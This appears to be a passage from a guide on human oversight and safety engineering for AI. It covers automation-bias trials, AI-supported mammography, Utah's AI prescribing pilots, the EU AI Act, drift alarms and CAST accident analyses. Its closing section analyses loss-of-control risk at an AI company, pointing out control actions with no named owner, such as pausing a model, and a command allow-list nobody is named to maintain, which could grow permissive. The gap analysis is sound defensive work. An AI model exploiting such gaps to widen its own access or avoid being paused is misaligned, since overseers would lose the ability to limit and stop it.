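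Teaching people about AI isn't enough to keep its errors from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

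A warning attached to the individual case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All of them assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and saw a traffic light for each case, with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

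The interval is wide. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Qazi and colleagues deliberately put the errors into the advice. When a real model gets a case wrong, the three models behind the traffic light may get it wrong too, and a green light would then make the mistake more convincing.

### Whether explanations help

Many designers expect people to catch more errors if the AI explains itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

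| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost none. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave one diagnosis. A further analysis, limited to cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant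 benefit from the reasoning, though it excluded the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

The list of five had the clearest effect, and it was a bad one. The radiologists mostly accepted the first item even when it was wrong, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

Stein reports a larger gap between the effects of good and bad advice. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased advice, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

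Some overseers catch most errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of its responses, but they usually noticed them, and cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall. In one case, AMIE's response included a feature of a heart scan that wasn't in the scan's report, so a cardiologist could catch the error by reading the report. Errors are easier to catch when the overseer can compare the AI's output with the original evidence.

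### Keeping overseers alert

At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard expressed concern that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves. Suppose the council's agent writes 1,000 drafts a week, of which 5 percent are wrong, and the officers catch 80 percent of the errors. Ten wrong letters go out. If the council then buys a model that is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but the officers relax and catch only 20 percent of the errors, eight wrong letters still go out, even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

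The council has to measure how many errors the officers catch to find out whether this is happening. It could add some drafts with known errors to the queue and use a separate program to stop them from reaching claimants. If the officers catch 12 of 20, their catch rate is roughly 60 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. Bye suggests a similar "wild idea", a system that would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. In a nuclear control room, the test cases would have to be kept separate from the live plant.

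Overseers can also form a view before they see the AI's. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a sentencing tool that requires judges to write down their reasoning before it shows them a risk score, then asks them to reconcile the two if they differ. The extra time this takes belongs in the workload calculation. The council might require this step for decisions that stop a payment and for a random tenth of the rest.

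Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each person assumed someone else had checked. Feeling personally accountable reduced both kinds of error, but having to follow a procedure did not.

### The Uber test car

The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman with a bicycle, shows how poorly a supervisor's role can suit a person. The car's only operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but Htin reports that the operator was streaming a television show.

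The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that reliable automation produces. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

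On the checklist, the operator had authority, since she could brake or steer at any time, but the feedback she received was poor. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, partly to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. She therefore had to detect the danger herself, after many uneventful trips along the same route. A second person, a camera that checked where she was looking, or an earlier warning would have made the task easier.

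### A division of work that helped

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A large trial there tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening.

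Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain the procedure:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but first read the images without the AI's marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then read them again with suspicious areas marked.
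4. They called back the women with the highest 1 percent of scores for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.
5. If the AI failed to process an examination, it went through the standard procedure.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The AI never cleared a woman by itself, so it mainly determined whether there was a second reader.

If the scores are used to give 90 percent of examinations one reading and 10 percent two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45 percent less work. Lång and colleagues measured a 44.3 percent reduction among the first 80,000 women, counting the meetings where radiologists discussed difficult cases.

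The final results were also good for patients. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, and standard screening detected 73.8 percent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer. The main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure. They could not conclude that it was better, because the interval included 1.

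Several features of the trial match the checklist. The radiologists could overrule the AI, had the original images and were skilled enough to read them alone, and the lighter workload left time for the hardest cases. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The single reader also remained important, because in earlier studies of the same software, 10 to 13 percent of cancers detected by screening had scores below 10.

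According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the trial covered only one round of screening. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on the AI's score, and so might these radiologists after five years of seeing low scores on healthy women.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce oversight as evidence accumulates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments for adults. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that,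 a physician reviews a sample each week.

The AI can only choose from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These limits protect patients at every stage, even if the reviewer isn't paying attention. They also make later review more reasonable than it would be for stronger drugs.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements, up to 4 in 100 recommendations, were about dangerous mistakes rather than matters of taste. The number of patients also limits what each stage can show. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 percent. After 600 cases without one, that upper bound falls to about 0.5 percent.

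The weekly sample is weaker still at revealing rare errors. Suppose 1 prescription in 200 is harmful and the physician checks 20 a week. The chance of seeing at least one harmful prescription in a given week is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 0.095

That is less than 10 percent. It would take about 30 weeks to reach a 95 percent chance. The physician would learn more by adding every patient who reports a side effect or stops treatment early.

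Utah's separate pilot for renewing existing prescriptions has longer stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician considered the disputed cases, the share of renewals that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97 percent. Physicians evidently disagree with each other too, so a project team needs to decide before starting which kinds of disagreement count as errors.

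A patient count is an easy threshold to administer, but it should come with a limit on serious errors and a rule for returning to stricter review. A new version of the model should also go back to an earlier stage, because the first 100 cases were evidence about the old version.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the AI in the acne pilot is a medical device that needs federal review.

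### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, makes human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

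- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

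These duties cover most of the checklist. They cover time least well, because neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee. A benefits office could train its officers well, give each one a stop button and still send them 40 cases an hour. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because the physicians with 20 hours of AI training were still misled.

Under the original Act, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the amended text before planning around any of these dates.

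### Who takes the blame

Critics object that such duties can protect companies at the expense of operators. Htin describes the operator as a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. After the Arizona crash, Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Social workers who use risk scores face a similar problem. If they overrule the score and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow a biased score, people blame them for the bias. When a law requires people to do something no one can reliably do, some of them will inevitably break it.

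Htin still wants to keep human oversight, but would move much of the duty to the companies. An organisation that uses AI would have to design a role that suits human abilities and train people on failures. The developer would have to show that its system is robust enough to oversee, and both would have to monitor it and report failures. He bases this on a formula that US courts use for negligence, in which a party is at fault if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

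B < P × L

An organization is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a second reviewer would cost a clinic $80,000 a year and would prevent a 5 percent yearly chance of a $4 million injury. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the clinic is negligent if it leaves one reviewer with more cases than one person can review. Blaming the reviewer would not prevent the injury, because the reviewer could not have hired a colleague.

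Htin would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The standard gives companies a clear target, but a developer could complete the paperwork and still sell a system that nobody can supervise. A court would learn more from the human overseers' measured catch rate and the number of cases they review per hour.

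If Stein is right that personal accountability reduces errors, removing all responsibility from operators would also be a mistake. An employer can make that accountability fair by writing down, for each overseer, the maximum number of cases per hour, the evidence they must see and the actions they may take. An officer who approves a wrong letter without opening the file is then answerable for it. But if the office has sent that officer 40 cases an hour against a written limit of 25, the manager who exceeded the limit is answerable, and the officer should be able to close the queue.

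## How to learn from operation and investigate accidents

A limit of 25 cases an hour protects claimants only if an officer can check a case properly in less than two and a half minutes. If cases become more complicated, the office can keep to the limit and still send out wrong letters. Every hazard analysis depends on assumptions like this one, and people often discover that an assumption is wrong only once the system is in use.

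*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes monitoring the assumptions on which safety depends. It defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that somebody must act. Companies have mostly looked for general indicators that suit a whole industry, such as a maintenance backlog, but decades of effort have brought little progress. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

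### Which assumptions to monitor

An assumption can fail because the designers misunderstood the system, because staff run it differently than the designers expected, or because something changes later. The hospital's analysts might therefore record the assumptions that the model misranks about 2 percent of referral letters, that a clerk checks for unreadable scans every evening, and that new letters still resemble the training data.

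Leveson advises analysts to ask whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. The severity of the hazard then determines which assumptions matter most. Estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a battery failure on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the expected rate.

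This approach produces long lists of risks. An early version, applied to a new safety organisation at NASA, identified 250, though most needed built-in safeguards rather than continual checks.

### Indicators, alarm levels and owners

For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption fails. Someone must also be responsible for checking and following up, preferably a person who isn't under pressure to keep the project on schedule. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder to explain a warning away. For the hospital, the benefits office and the warehouse, the records might look like this:

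| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm level | Owner and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads every letter within two working days | Age of the oldest unread letter, checked hourly | One working day | Duty manager assigns a nurse to read it |
| The model misranks about 2% of letters | Errors in 200 randomly chosen letters each week | 10 errors | Clinical safety lead returns the queue to order of arrival and adds a nurse |
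| An officer can check a draft in 2.4 minutes | Average time for careful checks of 20 drafts each month | 2.4 minutes | Office manager lowers the hourly limit |
| No more than 20 robots work in a zone | Live count of robots | 20 robots | Shift supervisor keeps other robots out |

People can make an indicator useless by changing its alarm level. In 1984, a toxic gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The company had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money. Staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match the warmer conditions, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the accident had identified most of the dangerous practices, but Union Carbide never checked that anyone had corrected them. An organisation can reduce the risk of altered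 alarms and ignored warnings by requiring an independent person to approve any change to an alarm level, and by setting a deadline for responding to each warning.

There is little evidence for this kind of programme. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to identify 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. The trial shows that the analysis gave staff useful ideas, but not that it prevented accidents.

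### A worked drift alarm

Drift is a gradual change in data, behaviour or working practice that makes earlier safety evidence out of date. Suppose nurses recheck 200 randomly chosen letters a week. The model normally misranks 2 percent, so they expect to find four errors. The hospital wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 8 percent, or 16 errors a week, which is close to the rise after the change of lamps in Negri's warehouse scenario. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k errors in n letters is:

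P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the error rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from n. Adding up these chances shows how different alarm levels would perform:

| Alarm level | False alarm in a normal week | Missed alarm in a week with 8% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 errors | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 12 errors | 0.1% | 11.7% |

An alarm at 10 errors is a reasonable compromise, with roughly a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 4 percent chance of missing the change. It would sound needlessly about once every two and a half years. But a hospital with 50 such indicators would get a false alarm about every three weeks, so it can't treat every alarm as an emergency. The chance of missing the change two weeks in a row is about 1 in 700.

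The alarm is much worse at detecting small changes. If the error rate doubled to 4 percent, the alarm would sound in 28 percent of weeks. The hospital could add a second alarm that sounds at 26 errors over four weeks. That alarm would miss a doubling about 12 percent of the time and give a false alarm in about 1 percent of four-week periods.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 10 percent of letters are handwritten, and the share of these that the model misranks rises from 2 to 22 percent while the rate for the rest stays at 2 percent. The overall rate would rise to only 4 percent, which is usually too low to trigger the weekly alarm. The nurses would need a separate sample of handwritten letters, because a random 200 would include only about 20.

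### Labels that arrive late or never

A drift alarm needs labels, which are the correct answers used to judge the model. A nurse can judge the urgency of a letter the same week, but a final diagnosis may take months. If the model scores 2,000 letters a week and the share it misranks rises from 2 to 8 percent, it misranks 120 more letters every week. If the hospital waited eight weeks for diagnoses, the model would misrank about 960 extra letters before the alarm could sound. It is better to use the nurses' judgements for the alarm and check them against the diagnoses later.

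The hospital can also monitor things that need no labels, such as the share of handwritten letters or the average score. These indicators react quickly, but they don't measure errors. The share of handwritten letters could double without causing any errors, and a change in medical guidelines could cause the model to start misranking familiar-looking letters.

Some cases are never labelled because of what the system decided. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claims, and investigators find fraud in 60 of them. They can calculate that 60 percent of the flags were right, but not how much fraud the model missed, because nobody investigated the other 900 claims. If they check 90 of those at random and find two frauds, they can estimate that the model missed about 20 frauds and caught 60 of about 80. This estimate is rough, and the true number missed could be anywhere from about 2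 to 70.

Missing labels need their own indicator. If nurses can't agree on 20 of the 200 letters and find 4 errors among the rest, there could be anywhere from 4 to 24 errors in total. Leaving out the disputed letters would make the model look safer as the letters got harder.

### When decisions shape later data

A system's decisions can also change which data people collect, as in the predictive policing that Dobbe describes. Suppose a benefits office can make 100 fraud inspections a week across two districts, and 5 percent of claims are fraudulent in each. It starts with 60 inspections in the north and 40 in the south, and finds three frauds in the north and two in the south. A model that learns from the number of frauds found will attribute 60 percent of fraud to the north and recommend the same split again. The data will seem to confirm this every week, although the two districts have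 the same fraud rate.

If the office concentrates more heavily on the district that looks worse, the imbalance grows. For example, if it divides inspections in proportion to the square of the number of frauds found in each district, the north's share will rise from 60 percent to 69, then 84, then 96. By then the office will have almost no data that could reveal its mistake.

Dividing frauds by inspections gives a rate of 5 percent in both districts. The office can only do this if it also records the inspections that found nothing. It should choose some claims at random every week and record how it chose each one, because the claims a model selected are not a fair sample of the district.

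A successful intervention can also distort the data used to retrain a model. If a programme of home visits keeps a very sick patient out of hospital, the patient's records will show low costs and few emergencies. A model retrained on those records may learn that similar patients are low-risk and may stop recommending visits for them. Developers therefore need to record who received help and to predict what would happen without it.

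### Changes that should reopen the analysis

Designers can foresee some changes and plan a review for when they occur, rather than wait for an indicator. Leveson calls such a planned review point a "signpost". In the warehouse, a signpost could require the facilities manager to consult the engineers before changing the lamps. Without it, the drop in accuracy would take about 69 days to trigger an investigation.

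Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, includes data updates, retraining and responses to incidents among the points at which things can go wrong. An urgent repair is therefore also a reason to look again. These are some of the changes that should reopen a hazard analysis:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates for each group, alarm levels, the guard, and what staff believe about the model's weaknesses |
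| New users or a new group of patients | Losses, hazards, training, and whether the old test data still apply |
| New data source or label | What the data really measure, who is missing, and how the system shows missing values |
| More authority, such as acting on a score automatically | The control structure, the unsafe control actions and people's ability to intervene |

When engineers reopen an analysis, they can find the assumptions a change affects and follow the links from those to scenarios and requirements, instead of starting from scratch. Finding out about the change is harder, because a supplier may update a model without telling its customers. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, and the hospital can run the same 100 test letters through the model every morning to see whether the scores have changed.

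### CAST and the care-management algorithm

After a loss, investigators can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the accident-investigation method based on STAMP, to ask why the control structure didn't prevent the loss and why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), from the Software Engineering Institute, demonstrates the method's five steps on a US algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care.

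*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) brought the algorithm to public attention. In its data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health-care research foundation.

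The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Its developers had left race out of its inputs, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, but this didn't remove the bias.

Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A check of enrolment numbers could have been falsely reassuring, because Black patients made up only about 12 percent of the sample and so seemed to be getting more than their share of places. A drift alarm based on cost predictions would not have helped either because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the classifiers predicted costs equally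 well for both groups.

The first step of CAST is to assemble the basic facts. Walsh and Schulker identify the loss as death or injury, the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients, and the constraint as a duty to enrol them. They then list the events, from the decision to ration an expensive programme to the discovery of the disparity. Their constraint is too simple, because the programme didn't have places for everyone who needed one. A constraint that the sickest patients must get the available places would have led more directly to the question of how sickness was measured.

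In the second step, investigators draw the control structure. Administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and machine-learning engineers train it on past insurance claims. The algorithm automatically enrols patients above the 97th percentile of risk and refers those above the 55th to doctors, who decide whether to enrol them.

The third step is to examine each controller's part in the loss:

| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons |
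|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted a poor substitute for need | They couldn't see how the model worked and had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Engineers | Chose cost as the thing to predict | They knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and also lacked feedback |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims rather than future needs |
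| Doctors | Did not enrol some of these patients either | The algorithm made some assignments automatically, and doctors trusted it or had similar biases |

Walsh and Schulker list the lack of a better measure among the reasons the engineers used cost. That reason is doubtful, because Walsh and Schulker later recommend predicting the number of active chronic conditions. A fuller investigation would establish whether the engineers had those data and, if so, why they used cost instead.

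In the fourth step, investigators look for flaws in the whole structure. The algorithm had a lot of authority, and nobody who could change it received feedback about its decisions. Administrators and doctors didn't know how it calculated scores, and the engineers lacked the doctors' knowledge of patients. Walsh and Schulker suggest counting the chronic conditions of enrolled patients. To reveal the disparity, a health system would have to compare patients from different groups with similar scores. It would also have to examine a random sample of patients who were not enrolled, because they suffered the harm.

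The fifth step produces a programme of improvements, with four recommendations in this case:

1. Include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
2. Predict something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions.
4. Consider other ways to divide the work, such as having the algorithm advise doctors or audit their decisions.

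The second recommendation has the best support. NIHCM reports that including the number of chronic illnesses in the prediction reduced the bias by 84 percent. Walsh and Schulker acknowledge that the fourth would help only if doctors didn't share the algorithm's bias. None of the four specifies who is responsible for it or what result should trigger an investigation. A health system could specify both by requiring its medical director to compare the average number of conditions in each group at the enrolment threshold every three months, and to investigate if the gap exceeds half a condition.

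*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The study's figures therefore don't automatically apply to other hospitals. Walsh and Schulker also end their diagram at the health system, leaving out insurers and regulators, who might have been able to require better checks.

### What 100 incidents had in common

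Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They started with the incidents that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had classified, which number more than 200 according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Walsh and Schulker then focused on those in which an AI system caused tangible harm or a near miss, whether or not the AI controlled a physical machine. They don't explain how they arrived at exactly 100.

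They identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly caused by vehicles and other mobile systems that came too close to something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mostly because social, judicial and workplace decision aids led to unjustified sanctions or withheld benefits.

None of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, so an analyst can begin with hazards that safety engineers already know, although the causes and remedies may be specific to AI.

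The review can't show how often AI systems cause harm, because the database doesn't record how many systems operate without incident. The mix of cases in the database also changes over time. In an MIT incident timeline, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A list based on older cases could therefore give too little weight to deliberate misuse.

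To get better reports as well as more of them, Turri proposes a compulsory national repository for first-hand accounts that investigators can verify, with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

AI developers can also learn from industries with a longer record of accidents. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from disasters in fields such as spaceflight, nuclear power and banking. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two classes.) They argue that before many disasters, people knew of the danger but their organisations didn't act on it.

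Their first lesson is that organisations underestimate risk. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but NASA and its contractor, under pressure, overruled them. Similarly, the care-management algorithm's developers were explicitly worried about bias but didn't recognise it in their choice to predict cost.

Under business pressure, Boeing argued that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8. The new version had important differences, which Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI supplier makes the same mistake if it treats results from one hospital as proof that a model is safe in another.

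Kroll and colleagues also warn against constant rushing. The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner. The submarine later sank, though the cause remains disputed.

Organisations also suppress bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. They then changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the danger, much as the staff at Bhopal had changed their warning system. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off a run on the bank, and it collapsed.

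The chemical reactor and the Uber test car illustrate the last two lessons: safe components don't guarantee a safe system, and organisations push difficult decisions down to operators and then blame them for the result.

These lessons are plausible, but Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster. Many organisations rush their work without having a major accident, so the cases can't show how much haste or any other factor raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP needs changes for AI, and warn that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety.

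One of their suggestions, the premortem, is easy to try. A team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the possible reasons, which makes it easier for people to voice doubts. The team can then turn the most serious reasons into indicators.

### How investigations go wrong

Many investigations stop at operator error. In 2006, a Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The crew had chatted when the rules forbade it, and hadn't checked the airport signs or their compass heading. An investigator could have blamed the pilots and ended the investigation.

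MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents a fuller analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. Construction had changed the route to the runway, but the crew's chart didn't show this. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but under Comair's procedures it didn't reach the crew. The pilots believed many of the airport's lights were out, so an unlit runway didn't seem strange. One tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs, because the guidance to staff them separately was only verbal. The airport had passed its last three federal inspections with full marks, and its managers believed compliance was enough.

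Retraining the crew would have corrected none of these problems. To avoid hindsight bias, investigators should ask what people knew and which goals they were trying to balance, instead of listing what they should have done. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* adds that investigators sometimes identify causes but leave them out of the report because of organisational politics. An investigator who doesn't report to the managers involved has less reason to leave causes out.

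Investigations of AI accidents can also end too early, at the model. Replacing cost with a measure of illness would still have left the health system's administrators without feedback about who was missing out. They might not have noticed if the new measure was also biased, for example because doctors diagnose fewer illnesses in patients they rarely see.

Other investigations fail for lack of records. Outside researchers may be able to document a disparity, but they will struggle to explain it without access to the algorithm. To explain a single wrong decision, investigators need the input, the model version, the output and any threshold that applied. They also need to know what the person in charge saw and did, and whether a guard intervened.

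Kroll and colleagues also want this kind of traceability for design decisions. Software tools automatically save every version of the code, but teams often keep only informal notes on why they changed a requirement. Without a record of those reasons, investigators might learn that the engineers prioritized cost but not what alternatives they considered. Documents don't help much if nobody uses them, and keeping too many irrelevant ones can be worse than keeping none.

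An organisation can check before an accident whether its records are complete enough to investigate one. Once a month, someone outside the project could choose a decision at random and try to reconstruct it, from the original data to the effect on the person concerned. If the supplier won't release the model version or the logs have already expired, the organisation can then renegotiate the contract or extend the storage period.

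## How to analyse the organisation that develops and deploys the AI

An organisation can renegotiate a supplier's contract or keep logs for longer only if somebody has the authority to do so. Analysts find out who does by extending the control structure upwards from the machine and its operators to managers, safety teams, auditors and regulators. They treat a manager's approval of a new model as a control action like any other.

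### Three checks on every control action

For each control action in the larger diagram, analysts ask who issues it, what that person learns about the result, and whether the person can act in time. The owner should be a post that one person holds at any given moment, such as "duty manager". "The safety committee" isn't enough, because a committee can't respond immediately at any hour. The person must be able to notice, decide and act before harm occurs, which is the same test engineers apply to a guard.

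Suppose the council's housing-benefit office buys its agent from a supplier. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Control action | Owner | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's letters | Duty officer | An alert after each blocked message | Needs 15 minutes; the system holds letters for an hour |
| Approve a new model version | Head of service | Results on 100 test cases | Needs 5 days; the supplier gives 2 days' notice |
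| Change the rule about authorised recipients | Nobody | Complaints from claimants | Unknown |
| Audit the officers' checks | Council auditor | Number of drafts approved | Needs 3 weeks; due once a year |

Only the first action passes all three checks. The head of service can't finish testing before the new version arrives, so the contract has to give the office more notice or let it keep the old version. Nobody is responsible for the rule about recipients, so it will probably stay the same even when the office's work changes. The auditor learns how many drafts the officers approved, but would need to compare a sample with the claimants' files to find out whether they were right to approve them.

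Analysts should also examine each power together with the power to reverse it. For example, if a manager can give the agent more authority, somebody must be able to take it away at least as quickly.

### Control actions without an owner

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three of the methods described earlier to a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write and run code on the company's own systems. The main concern is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

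AI companies don't publish a complete description of their controls, so researchers assembled one for a generic company from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. The company they describe has many safeguards, including automated monitors, human review of code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running an AI agent's code.

The researchers used STECA to look for missing responsibilities in the description they had assembled. It had 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and they found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named executor:

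- deciding which sensitive internal systems the model may use, and keeping that decision up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The second and fourth are legal duties in California, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who performs them.

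Other safeguards have a person or program that enforces the rules, but nobody is named as responsible for writing them. For example, a program blocks any command that isn't on an approved list, but the public documents don't identify who maintains the list. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that a long series of small exceptions has made the list much more permissive.

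Stated feedback is also missing from five of the 21 relationships. Two of them belong to the executive responsible for safety, who makes scaling decisions and can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit.

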